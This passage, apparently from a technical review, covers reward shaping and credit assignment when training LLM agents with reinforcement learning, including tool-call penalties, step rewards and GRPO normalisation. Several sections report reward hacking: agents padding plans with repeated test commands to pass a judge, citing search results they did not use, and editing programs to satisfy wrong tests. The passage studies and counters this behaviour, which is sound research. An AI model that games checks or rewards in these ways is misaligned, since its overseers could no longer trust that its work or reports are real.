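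The direct reward has to be withdrawn early enough. After Wang's agents collapsed under a reward for predicting their observations, removing the cause of the collapse did not restore success. Zhao and colleagues chose to withdraw the reward between updates 20 and 30 after seeing the reward curves from the fixed-weight run, so a developer with a new task may have to let one run go wrong to find the right moment.

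Some of the excess also remained. The decaying-weight agent made almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent, which makes it more expensive to run, and limits cut off 6.2% of its attempts. The judge also adds computation during training. It reads ten steps at a time and judges them three times, so a 45-step attempt takes 15 calls. At that length, an update with 16 tasks and eight attempts at each takes 1,920 calls.

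Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, also phased out direct rewards when training an agent that divides work among parallel sub-agents. According to its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model tended to fall back on working alone, so Moonshot added a reward for creating sub-agents. That reward by itself encouraged the model to create sub-agents for no good reason. A second reward, for sub-tasks that the sub-agents completed, countered this. Moonshot reduced the weights of both rewards to zero during training so that the final model would be optimised for the task itself. This shows that a major developer found the method worth using, but it's weaker evidence than a comparison with a model trained without reducing the weights.

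### Paying the bonus only after success

Another remedy is to make the bonus depend on the outcome. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model to decide which of two long answers is better, with the option of searching Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature first. The reward was

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{verdict}} > 0]\;\lambda R_{\text{tool}}$$

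where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards choosing the right search tool, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A model that searches in the right place and then picks the wrong answer gets nothing.

When Hu and colleagues gave the tool reward regardless of the verdict, the model searched excessively during both training and testing. When they removed the reward, the model stopped searching and guessed, and its accuracy fell. Doubling the reward's weight, $\lambda$, made no statistically significant difference. Making the reward depend on the verdict therefore seems to matter more than the reward's size, although the only evidence they give of excessive searching is training curves and a description.

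The four-attempt group from earlier shows what the condition changes. With a bonus of 0.5 for a good query, the GRPO advantages are:

| Attempt | Bonus always paid | Bonus paid only on success |
|---|---|---|
| 1: good query, right answer | +1.34 | +1.35 |
| 2: poor query, right answer | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| 3: good query, wrong answer | −0.45 | −0.96 |
| 4: poor query, wrong answer | −1.34 | −0.96 |

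A failed attempt can no longer outscore a successful one, however many bonuses it would have collected. But training now reinforces good queries less strongly. They average +0.19 instead of +0.45 because the one in attempt 3 gets no credit.

In an all-fail group, no attempt earns the bonus, so every advantage is zero. This prevents a small bonus from being scaled up to full size, but it also removes the only signal the group could have provided. How much this matters depends on the task. A model that picks one of two answers at random is right half the time, so only about 3% of OpenReward's groups of five would contain no success. On the hardest software-engineering tasks described earlier, where an agent succeeded in 0.2% of attempts, about 98% of groups of eight would contain no success. A bonus that depends on success would almost never be given on these tasks, where the agent most needs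 guidance.

The condition also does not fix the scaling problem for groups in which every attempt succeeds. If all the verdicts are correct and only some attempts earned the tool reward, that reward alone determines the advantages, however small $\lambda$ is. At 90% accuracy, 59% of groups of five would be all-correct. The tool reward then has the most influence on tasks the model already handles well.

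The GDPO paper proposes the same kind of condition for a length reward. A response that stays within the length limit earns the reward only if its answer is also right, so the model can't collect this easy reward by writing short wrong answers.

### Partial credit for partial solutions

Rewarding progress can make stopping at an incomplete solution worthwhile. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to improve a program after seeing earlier versions and a failed test. In preliminary studies, the reward was the share of hidden tests passed, and the models learned to keep producing partly correct programs.

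Suppose a model can make a safe change that passes 80% of the tests, or attempt a rewrite that passes all of them half the time and none otherwise. The share of tests passed gives the safe change 0.8 and the rewrite an average of 0.5, so training favours the program that never works. Chen and colleagues replaced this reward with stages:

| Share of tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
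| Some, but fewer than half | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

The safe change now earns 0.2 and the rewrite averages 0.45.

The staged reward is the same for a program that passes 50% of the tests as for one that passes 95%. To distinguish them partly, Chen and colleagues add 0.1 times the change in pass rate from the best earlier version. The large gap between rewards of 0.2 and 1 helps only if at least one program in the group passes every test. If none does, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the smaller differences up to match the effect the large gap would have had.

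Training with the staged reward raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the LiveCodeBench programming problems from 32.3% to 38.5%. Chen and colleagues report no comparable score for the original reward, so the result shows that the stages can work but leaves unclear how much they help.

Chen and colleagues' models also learned to rely too much on test feedback. When the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests, models often changed a program to satisfy a wrong test. They counted 855 such changes in a version of Qwen3 that had also had an earlier round of reinforcement learning, compared with 229 in the original model. Adding wrong tests to the training data cut the number to 85 but lowered the LiveCodeBench score by about half a point.

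### Going through the motions

An agent can also earn the reward for an action by doing something that only looks like that action. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), a software-engineering agent first writes a plan with several stages. After the attempt, programs and a judge model check whether each stage met its goal. Some goals required repeated cycles of fixing and testing, but the agent could pass the judge model's check by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

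Wang and colleagues added a guard that can only subtract. Simple programs look for known kinds of padding, such as repeated commands or commands that do nothing, and flag the steps that contain them. An unflagged step earns nothing extra, so the guard doesn't create a new reward to collect. The combined rewards are:

| | Stage goal met | Stage goal missed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | 1.5 | 0.5 |
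| Failed attempt | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Flagged step in a successful attempt | −1 | −1 |
| Flagged step in a failed attempt | −1 | −1.2 |

These rewards apply only in groups where none of the attempts succeed or at least 75% do. The other groups use the outcome signal alone, because Wang and colleagues consider it reliable enough there.

Unlike a bonus that depends on success, this scheme still rewards progress in groups where every attempt fails, because meeting a stage's goal earns 0.4 more than missing it. But the guard against padding is weaker in those groups. If half the steps in a stage earn −0.8 and half earn −1.2, the mean is −1, so a flagged step with a reward of −1 gets an advantage of zero. Training then doesn't reinforce padding, but it doesn't make it less likely either.

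Wang and colleagues tested the guard by training a nine-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the model solved 44.0% of the problems before training, 49.4% after training without the guard, and 56.0% after training with it. Without the guard, repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, and total tool calls were 18.7% higher than with the guard. The step rewards apparently still helped when the agent could game them, but much less.

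The main drawback is that someone has to write the list of patterns, so this kind of guard catches only the tricks its designers have seen or thought of.

Search agents can make valid tool calls without basing their reasoning or answers on the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. Inspecting the calls would miss it because each one looks normal, but one can test for it by altering the retrieved text. If the agent's reasoning and answer stay the same after an important change, it wasn't using the text.

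Ma and colleagues also track how evenly an agent spreads its calls over the available tools:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of tools and $p_k$ is the share of calls to tool $k$. The measure is 1 when an agent uses four tools equally, and about 0.12 when it makes 97% of its calls to one tool and 1% to each of the others. The measure fell during the training of DeepResearcher, an agent rewarded for correct format and correct answers. This is only indirect evidence of hacking, because an agent may also settle on one tool if it works best for the agent's questions.

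Their remedy requires the agent to say after each search whether the results helped and, if so, to cite them by number. A step earns +1 if the statement is well formed, consistent and cites results that exist, and −1 otherwise. An agent could earn this by citing results at random, so a second reward depends on whether the cited text affects the model's judgment. The training code damages that text, and the reward is the resulting drop in the model's probability of calling it helpful. A drop from 0.9 to 0.4 earns 0.5. A third reward checks the final answer against the cited evidence. As training proceeds, weight shifts from these process rewards to the outcome reward.

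With this training, the spread of calls across tools settled at an intermediate level instead of collapsing. The method needs extra model passes on the damaged text and requires the agent to write a verdict after every search. It also tests the model's stated opinion of the evidence, which may change even if the answer would not.

### Sums, averages and the worst step

Whether an agent gains by repeating a rewarded action depends on how the training code combines step rewards. If it sums them, the total grows with every rewarded step. Ma and colleagues instead average the citation rewards over the steps after the first, so ten searches with valid citations earn no more than one. Answering without any search earns 0, so the first search still raises the reward.

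An average still lets good steps make up for a bad one. *Stop Summation* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, proposes a method called PURE that credits each step with the lowest reward from that step onwards. Suppose a process reward model gives four steps scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Credit as a sum | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
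| Credit as a minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Adding a fifth step with a score of 0.9 raises all four sums by 0.9 but does not change the four minimums. With the minimum as credit, the model can raise the credit of its first step only by improving the second step.

In experiments with three base models, summing the scores of a process reward model made training collapse almost at once. Using the minimum score instead of the sum reached accuracy similar to training on checked answers, with about 30% as many updates. The models could still exploit the learned scores, however, and the best results came from also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

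The minimum suits mathematics because one wrong step usually invalidates a proof. It suits agents less well because they can often undo a mistake. If an agent clicks the wrong button, goes back and then completes the purchase, the low score for the wrong click may still determine the credit for every step before it. A mistakenly low score from the judge has the same effect, and longer attempts are more likely to contain one.

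## What happens to useful actions when shaping penalises them?

Developers often penalise an agent slightly for every tool call, either to save computation or to stop it from overusing its tools. The penalty applies to useful calls as well as wasted ones, so the agent learns to keep making a useful call only if the call increases its expected reward by more than the penalty.

### The break-even point

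Suppose success earns $R$ and each call costs $c$. The agent succeeds with probability $p$ if it answers directly and $p + \Delta$ if it makes one call first. Its expected reward is $pR$ without the call and $(p+\Delta)R - c$ with it, so the call pays for itself only if

$$\Delta > \frac{c}{R}$$

With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.1 per tool call, the agent gets a higher expected reward by skipping any call that raises its chance of success by less than 10 percentage points. A search that raises that chance from 50% to 58% is useful, but training discourages it.

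Some calls help only in combination. If the opera-house question takes two queries, and together they raise the chance of a right answer from 75% to 90%, the gain of 0.15 outweighs the penalty for one query but not for two. The agent then gets the highest expected reward by making neither.

The gain from a call can also change during training. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of a tool into failures it corrects and successes it ruins. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time without a tool, and a call corrects 30% of its failures and ruins 10% of its successes. Then $\Delta$ is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the call isn't worth making if the penalty is 0.1. If the model learns to ruin only 2% of its successes, $\Delta$ rises to about 0.11 and the call becomes worth making.

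In experiments with two vision models and an image-zooming tool, training mainly reduced the harm and did little to correct more failures. A model that improves without the tool has fewer failures left to correct, which also lowers $\Delta$.

### How a cost changes the best policy

Yi and Song prove more generally that rewarding a pattern of action can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can submit its answer at once, with a 90% chance of being right, or check it first, with a 93% chance. A penalty of 0.05 for checking lowers the value of checking to 0.88, so submitting at once becomes the best policy. In the earlier example, a bonus did the reverse by making searching the best policy, even though it led to more wrong answers. In both cases, nothing later in the attempt cancels the bonus or penalty.

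The best policy also depends on whether the agent can tell hard tasks from easy ones. Suppose checking adds 0.10 to the expected reward on hard tasks and nothing on easy ones, and 30% of tasks are hard. If each check carries a penalty of 0.05, an agent that recognises hard tasks should still check on those. For an agent that can't recognise them, the average gain from checking is 0.03, which is less than the penalty, so it should never check.

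For this reason, Yi and Song used only task scores to train a controller that chooses when a fixed language model should retrieve, check, revise or submit. Across eight settings, the share of attempts that included a check before submission rose from almost zero to between 5.6% and 17.8%. Forcing a check before every submission changed accuracy by only −2.3 to +0.3 points, which suggests that indiscriminate checking helped little, if at all.

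The learned controller gained 18.2 points on simulated customer-service tasks. It used checking in only 17.2% of attempts, so checking can't account for the whole gain, even if every check turned a score of zero into a perfect one.

### Groups in which every attempt succeeds

The break-even calculation depends on the size of the penalty, but GRPO's normalisation cancels that size when every attempt succeeds, just as it cancels the size of a bonus when every attempt fails. Suppose each call carries a penalty of $c$ and four attempts all succeed, two with one call and two with two calls. Each reward lies $0.5c$ from the mean and the standard deviation is also $0.5c$, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Even a penalty of 0.001 therefore discourages the second call as strongly as GRPO discourages failure in a group with two successes and two failures.

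This can make training discourage a call that adds much more to the expected reward than its penalty takes away. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time after one search and 98% after two, and each search carries a penalty of 0.01. The second search adds 0.08 to the expected outcome reward, eight times its penalty. In groups with two one-search attempts and two two-search attempts, all four succeed 78% of the time, and each two-search attempt then gets a normalised advantage of −1. Averaged over all such groups, including those with failures, two-search attempts get about −0.69. Without the penalty, they would average about +0.09.

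Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation makes the break-even calculation hold again. Two-search attempts then have an average advantage of +0.035, half of 0.08 − 0.01.

When every attempt in a group fails, a penalty per call favours the attempts that stopped after the fewest calls, much as Yu's length penalty favoured the shortest wrong answers. Some methods avoid this by multiplying the success reward by an efficiency factor, which leaves every failed attempt at zero, but this doesn't help when every attempt succeeds.

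### When agents stop calling tools

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that strong penalties early in training can stop an agent from exploring its tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. They didn't test this by training a model with a uniform penalty, but their results show why it could happen. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 52.6% on five mathematics benchmarks without tools, 45.5% when prompted to use them, and 60.2% after GRPO training with tools. Tool use lowered the model's scores at first, so a penalty would have added to the pressure against it before the model had learned to use tools well, and a model that rarely calls tools has few attempts to learn from.

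Tool calls can also disappear when the reward does not penalise them. *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model sees a sample of frames and can call a tool to inspect particular stretches of the video. After supervised training on example calls, it averaged 2.5 calls per attempt. Under plain GRPO, with a reward based only on accuracy and correct formatting, the average fell to about zero within seven updates.

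Yang and colleagues explain that the sampled frames were often enough to answer the question, so the reward didn't consistently favour calling the tool. In break-even terms, $\Delta$ was close to zero, so even a small hidden penalty could outweigh the benefit of a call. Formatting may have added such a penalty, since only 47.4% of sampled attempts contained a properly formed tool call before reinforcement learning began.

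A penalty for skipping the tool preserved the calls, but the formatting stayed poor. The researchers also varied the number of frames from 4 to 64, which raised the benefit of calling the tool by making some questions harder to answer without a closer look. This change alone kept the average at 1.36 calls, but the formatting was again poor. The full method added rewards for closing format tags and for well-formed calls, and averaged 0.21 calls. Without the reward for well-formed calls, the average was 0.04.

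Losing the tool calls lowered scores only modestly. Plain GRPO scored 57.5% on LongVideoBench and the full method scored 60.4%, while on five other tests the two were within 1.1 points. Call counts from training can also be misleading. The full method's count of 0.21 comes from randomly sampled attempts. When the trained model always chose its most likely next token, it used the tool on at least 99.6% of the questions in every test.

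### Charging only for unnecessary calls

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, penalised only tool calls that a judge model rated unnecessary. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, with access to web search and Python. In one run, every factual question carried a label that looked like the name of a web index. The model learned to search when the label was present, even on problems where searching was useless. Its search rate on GSM8K was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it.

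The remedy was to subtract 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. The search rate on labelled GSM8K problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. On harder mathematics problems, the search rate fell from 22.6% to 0% and accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.2%.

A penalty of 0.5 on every call would discourage any call that raised the chance of success by less than 50 percentage points. A perfect judge would penalise only useless calls. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of useful calls, their average penalty is 0.05 and the break-even point falls to 5 percentage points.

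The judge's instructions cause some errors. A tool call counts as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it, so a double-check that raises accuracy from 80% to 90% counts as unnecessary. The judge also has no information about what the model in training can do without the tool.

Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on mathematics problems, so their results don't show whether it also reduced searches on factual questions, where the model needed them. Each run used one seed and lasted 30 updates.

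### Penalties that depend on difficulty

Chen and colleagues make the penalty for extra calls depend on how often the group succeeds. They multiply each attempt's reward $R_i$ by a factor:

$$\tilde R_i = \left[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(n_i - n_{\min})}\right] R_i$$

Here $d$ is the share of attempts that failed, $n_i$ is the number of calls in the attempt, and $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt. With $\beta = 1$, the paper's usual setting, the penalty for the first extra call in a correct attempt is 0.63 times the group's success rate. In a group of 16, that is 0.08 if two attempts succeed, 0.32 if eight do, and 0.63 if all do. The model must answer without tools in at least two attempts per group, to show whether the task needs any.

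The penalty is therefore weak early in training, when most attempts fail. Chen and colleagues found that different values of $\beta$ gave similar accuracy over roughly the first 25 updates, while very large values reduced accuracy later. The penalty becomes severe on tasks the model has nearly mastered. At a success rate of 94%, the penalty for an extra call is about 0.59, so training would discourage the second search in the earlier example even without division by the standard deviation.

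With a seven-billion-parameter model, this reward shaping reduced the average number of calls on HotpotQA from 3.49 to 1.99 and raised the word-overlap score from 51.2 to 54.1. On mathematics problems, the average number of calls hardly changed, from 1.06 to 1.03, while accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.0%. The penalty evidently removed calls that weren't helping on average, but it may also have removed some useful ones, which these averages wouldn't show.

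### Call budgets

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, instead allow a number of calls before any penalty applies. Their tasks have reference solutions. If the reference makes $n$ calls, the budget $B$ and the penalty are

$$B = n + \lceil 0.5\,n \rceil, \qquad \text{penalty} = 0.5 \times \frac{\max(0,\ \text{calls} - B)}{B}$$

A four-call task has a budget of six calls. An attempt with eight calls gets a penalty of 0.5 × 2/6 = 0.17, which has a weight of 0.15 and so lowers the total reward by 0.025. Attempts with four, five or six calls get no penalty, so there is no difference in penalty between them for normalisation to magnify.

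The researchers compared this with a flat budget equal to the reference's number of calls, using a four-billion-parameter model:

| Call penalty | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with room for extra calls | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

The flat budget did worse than no penalty on the two benchmarks with longer interactions. This supports the idea that penalising exploration is harmful, but the size of the effect is uncertain because changing only the model that generated the training data lowered the BFCL score by 6.4 points, almost as much as the flat budget did.

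Extra calls can also lower another part of the reward, the share of calls that use tools named in the reference, which has a weight of 0.2. If an agent makes the four reference calls and then one call to another tool, this share falls to 4/5 and the reward falls by 0.04. That is more than the 0.025 penalty for exceeding the budget by two calls.

### Penalising failed calls instead of all calls

A reward can also target calls that don't work. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSciVer*, trained models to judge scientific claims using tools that read tables, charts and figures. Their penalties depend on the type of error:

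| Error | First time | Each further time |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Call that fails to run | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Any tool error, with no valid final answer | −0.40 | |

The total can't fall below −1.5 and is weighted by 0.1. A first failed call therefore lowers the reward by 0.03, compared with the 1 given for a right answer. If 20% of calls fail to run, the expected penalty for a first call is 0.006, so the call is worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.6 percentage points.

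However, Zhou and colleagues also multiply the answer reward by an efficiency factor based on the fewest tool calls in any correct attempt. If that number is one, an attempt with two calls keeps 87% of its reward. If it is zero, an attempt with one call keeps 90% and one with two calls keeps 77%. The model chooses between two verdicts on each claim, so a blind guess is right about half the time. A single correct guess made without a tool therefore lowers the reward for every correct attempt in the group that used one.

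TFAS (Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping), the training method from *The Cost of Failure*, has no penalty for the number of calls. It scores each attempt by the share of its calls that ran successfully. Like GDPO, it normalises this score separately from the success reward before combining the two:

$$\hat A = (1-\lambda)\,\hat A^{\text{success}} + \lambda\,\hat A^{\text{tool}}$$

The tool score can still differ between attempts when all of them succeed or all fail. The table applies each method to the group of four successful attempts that make 1, 1, 2 and 2 calls, using GRPO normalisation and $\lambda = 0.5$. It assumes that the reference solution needs one call and that the second call uses the same tool as the first.

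| Method | Advantage if the second call works | Advantage if it fails to run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per call | −1 | −1 |
| Penalty scaled by difficulty (Chen and colleagues) | −1 | −1 |
| Call budget (Abdelaziz and colleagues) | 0 | −1 |
| Error penalties and efficiency factor (Zhou and colleagues) | −1 | −1 |
| TFAS | 0 | −0.5 |

(The call-budget method penalises the failed call through a separate reward for valid calls.)

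TFAS has the opposite weakness, because it gives an attempt with no tool calls a tool score of zero. If one attempt answers correctly without a tool and three others succeed with working calls, the direct answer gets an advantage of −0.87. An agent can also offset a failed call by making more easy ones, since one failure in two calls gives a score of 0.5 and one in ten gives 0.9.

Failed calls also harm the rest of an attempt. Inserting one failed action into an unfinished ALFWorld attempt, without changing the state of the game, lowered success by 4.3 to 4.7 points, compared with 0.9 to 2.3 points for neutral text of the same length. The outcome reward already reflects this harm, so TFAS mainly provides a more direct signal for avoiding it.

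TFAS achieved the highest accuracy in all six settings tested:

| Task and model size | Outcome reward only | Share of working calls added to the reward | TFAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with Python, 4 billion | 50.4% | 52.5% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics with Python, 8 billion | 55.1% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Chart questions, 4 billion | 44.3% | 46.5% | 49.3% |
| Chart questions, 8 billion | 49.2% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
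| ALFWorld, 4 billion | 17.8% | 20.9% | 24.3% |
| ALFWorld, 8 billion | 31.2% | 33.6% | 41.2% |

The last two columns use the same score and weight, so normalising the score separately seems to matter. The ALFWorld gains are the largest but also the hardest to interpret, because training on the outcome reward alone did not raise the larger model's success rate above its initial 31.4%. In other studies, GRPO has trained much smaller models to solve most ALFWorld tasks.

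## Does step-level credit train better agents than the final reward alone?

GRPO's results on the same benchmark vary so much between research groups that beating one group's GRPO run proves little. A fair test changes only the reward or the credit and keeps the rest of the training the same. Most studies that come close change the reward, which is different from changing how credit is divided among steps. Suppose a coding agent gets eight of ten tests to pass. A graded final reward would give it 0.8. Intermediate rewards of 0.1 for each test fixed would also total 0.8, so GRPO with trajectory-level credit would treat the two reward schemes the same. Step-level credit would give the steps that fixed a test higher advantages than the others.

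The case for step-level credit is strongest when tasks are long and successes are rare. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for one action is about 100 times worse in a 100-step task than in a single response. Noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so training would need about 10,000 times as many samples to compensate. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a model that learns from one step also changes how it acts in similar ones. Still, there is some evidence of the problem in practice. According to Zhang's survey, the 2025 study RAGEN found that agents trained with trajectory-level credit began repeating the same actions. In the video-editing experiments, step rewards with a decaying weight helped mainly on the longest tasks.

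### Changing how often rewards arrive

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on TextWorld, a text adventure game that can reward progress as well as completion. They varied how often rewards arrived and trained for 3,000 episodes each time. The model succeeded in 29% of games before training and reached the following rates afterwards:

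| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (completion only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

The most frequent rewards helped both algorithms, but PPO gained nothing at the middle frequency. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that the best frequency depends on the algorithm. They give one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so a single bad run could also explain the 29%.

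They also compared algorithms on longer TextWorld quests of at least eight steps. The same model started at 28% and reached 72% with PPO, 47% with RLOO and 36% with GRPO. PPO's critic gives every token its own advantage, so this result supports finer credit, although PPO also differs from GRPO in other ways. Such critics are unusual in the field. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all methods for language models estimate credit from full returns, without predicting what is still to come.

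The largest effect in the guide comes from software engineering. An eight-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO to fix real code on 90 SWE-Gym tasks. Its score rose from 4% to 4.2% when it was rewarded only for passing every test, and to 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed. When judge models wrote the tests, the scores were 7.2% and 9.3%.

This supports partial credit, but apparently not step-level credit, since the share of tests passed seems to be a graded final reward. The guide calls these scores success rates, but its description of the experiments says SWE-Gym results are shares of tests passed. If the second description is right, one of the two rewards trained the model on exactly what the evaluation measured. The evaluation also used only 25 tasks.

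*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, where an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against common-sense rules, such as not inventing a hotel, and against the user's requirements, such as a budget. The itinerary succeeds only if it passes every check.

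One reward counted only success. A second added a point for meeting all the common-sense rules and another for meeting all the requirements. An itinerary that met every requirement but broke one common-sense rule would therefore earn 0 under the first reward and 1 under the second. A third also added the share of checks passed in each category. A fourth started out the same as the third, then switched to counting only success during training.

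| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Success and complete categories | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| All scores | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| All scores, then success only | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that outcome-only feedback is insufficient for long tasks because it never scored highest. But it came within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best reward, and with 1,000 test tasks, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The choice of training tasks mattered more. With the last reward in the table, the three-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% when trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and 25.9% when trained only on hard ones.

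Wu and colleagues also tested the seven-billion-parameter model on question answering with a search tool, a task it had not been trained on. Its average accuracy was 41.9% before reinforcement learning and 36.7% after training on all the scores. They attribute the drop to overly dense rewards, but training on success alone also lowered accuracy, to 38.7%. Training on the reward for complete categories raised it slightly, to 42.9%.

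All four rewards score the finished itinerary, so this study doesn't test step-level credit either. Wu and colleagues leave bonuses for single steps to future work.

### The credit GRPO gives to shared openings

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that GRPO with only an outcome reward already gives different credit to different parts of an attempt. Suppose three of four attempts at the opera-house question open with an identical query, and two of these succeed. The fourth attempt opens with a different query and fails. The advantages of the four attempts are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The three copies of the shared query follow identical text, so their gradients are identical and their advantages add up to +1, or +1/3 per copy.

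A process reward could have produced the same number. Score the shared query by the average outcome of the attempts that begin with it, which is 2/3. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (2/3 − 1/2)/(1/2) = +1/3. The failed attempt's query therefore gets positive credit in effect, although GRPO assigned it −1. In general, for a set $S$ of attempts that are identical up to and including some token,

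$$\sum_{i \in S} \hat A_i = |S| \times \frac{\bar R_S - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of attempts in the set, $\bar R_S$ is their mean reward and $\bar R$ is the mean of the whole group. The right-hand side is what a process reward model would give if it estimated each opening's value by sampling completions.

The theorem assumes that the loss averages over all tokens in the group, without dividing by each attempt's length, and that training makes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. It matters in practice only if attempts share exactly the same openings. Sullivan and Koller checked this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With six attempts per problem, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap at all. However, a single shared first word counts as overlap, so the share of each attempt that lay in a shared opening is more informative.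 That share rose sharply as accuracy levelled off, so the model received the most implicit credit when it had little left to learn.

The implicit credit probably covers even less for agents. Once two attempts differ by one word of reasoning or one retrieved passage, nothing after that point counts as shared, so each later token gets only its own attempt's outcome as credit. If two agents describe their plans differently and then open the same kitchen cabinet, the implicit credit doesn't compare those two actions, whereas GiGPO would. Sullivan and Koller question whether GRPO needs explicit step rewards, but they tested only single-response mathematics and a toy problem.

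They also consider it a flaw that total credit grows with the number of attempts sharing an opening. If three attempts share an opening and only one succeeds, training may penalize the opening three times, making the successful attempt less likely too. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of attempts that share it. It raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.4% to 55.8% without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. A one-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1.6 points without the penalty and lost 0.2 with it.

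This may not be a flaw. The policy gradient is an average over attempts, so an opening the model writes three times as often should count three times as much. λ-GRPO may help because it keeps the model from settling on its most common openings too early, which would make it more a method for exploration than for credit assignment.

### Outcome-only training with more attempts

Pu, Li and colleagues argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that outcome-only training fails on long tasks mainly because developers sample too few attempts. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of including both successes and failures, while a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

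Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld, in which an agent writes and runs code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. They used 90 training tasks, with 32 attempts at each per update and up to 50 steps per attempt. An attempt earned 1 if it passed every test of the final state and 0 otherwise. To keep the model from drifting, they made only one update per batch and penalised departures from the original model. Within about ten updates, there were no longer any training tasks on which all 32 attempts failed. After 90 updates, success on new tasks had risen from 22.8% to 79.5%.

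They then retrained the model with one setting changed at a time:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | 77.7% |
| Average within each attempt before averaging across attempts | 74.1% |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% |
| No penalty for drifting | 72.5% |
| Eight attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% |

Partial credit didn't help here, and the number of attempts per task made a large difference. But the run with eight attempts per task also used only a quarter as many attempts in total. Pu and colleagues say the most important missing check of their central claim is a comparison at equal compute. The full run took 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours, so the method is simple but needs a lot of compute. Each row reports a single training run.

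None of these variants used step-level credit. The experiment shows that an agent can learn tasks of about 40 steps from the final outcome alone, but it doesn't rule out that finer credit would have helped. Pu and colleagues' model also scored higher than published agents trained with finer credit, such as SALT's 66.2%, but this is weak evidence because most of those agents used an older model. Software reliability also had a large effect. Similar runs levelled off at around 47% before the researchers fixed faults in the environment's servers.

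The same approach raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%, with 16 attempts per task. The reward again depended only on how each attempt ended, but it included a penalty of 0.2 for crashing, running out of time or producing no usable change to the code.

Partial credit made a large difference in Wang and Ammanabrolu's software experiment and almost none in this one, perhaps because the starting success rates differed. At a 4% success rate, only 28% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. At 22.8%, 87% would, as would nearly all groups of 32. These figures ignore differences between tasks, which make mixed groups rarer. If so, partial credit helps when success is too rare to learn from, and more attempts or easier tasks can solve the same problem. Pu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that a program can check,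 and their model could already solve some tasks before training.

### What a claim about credit requires

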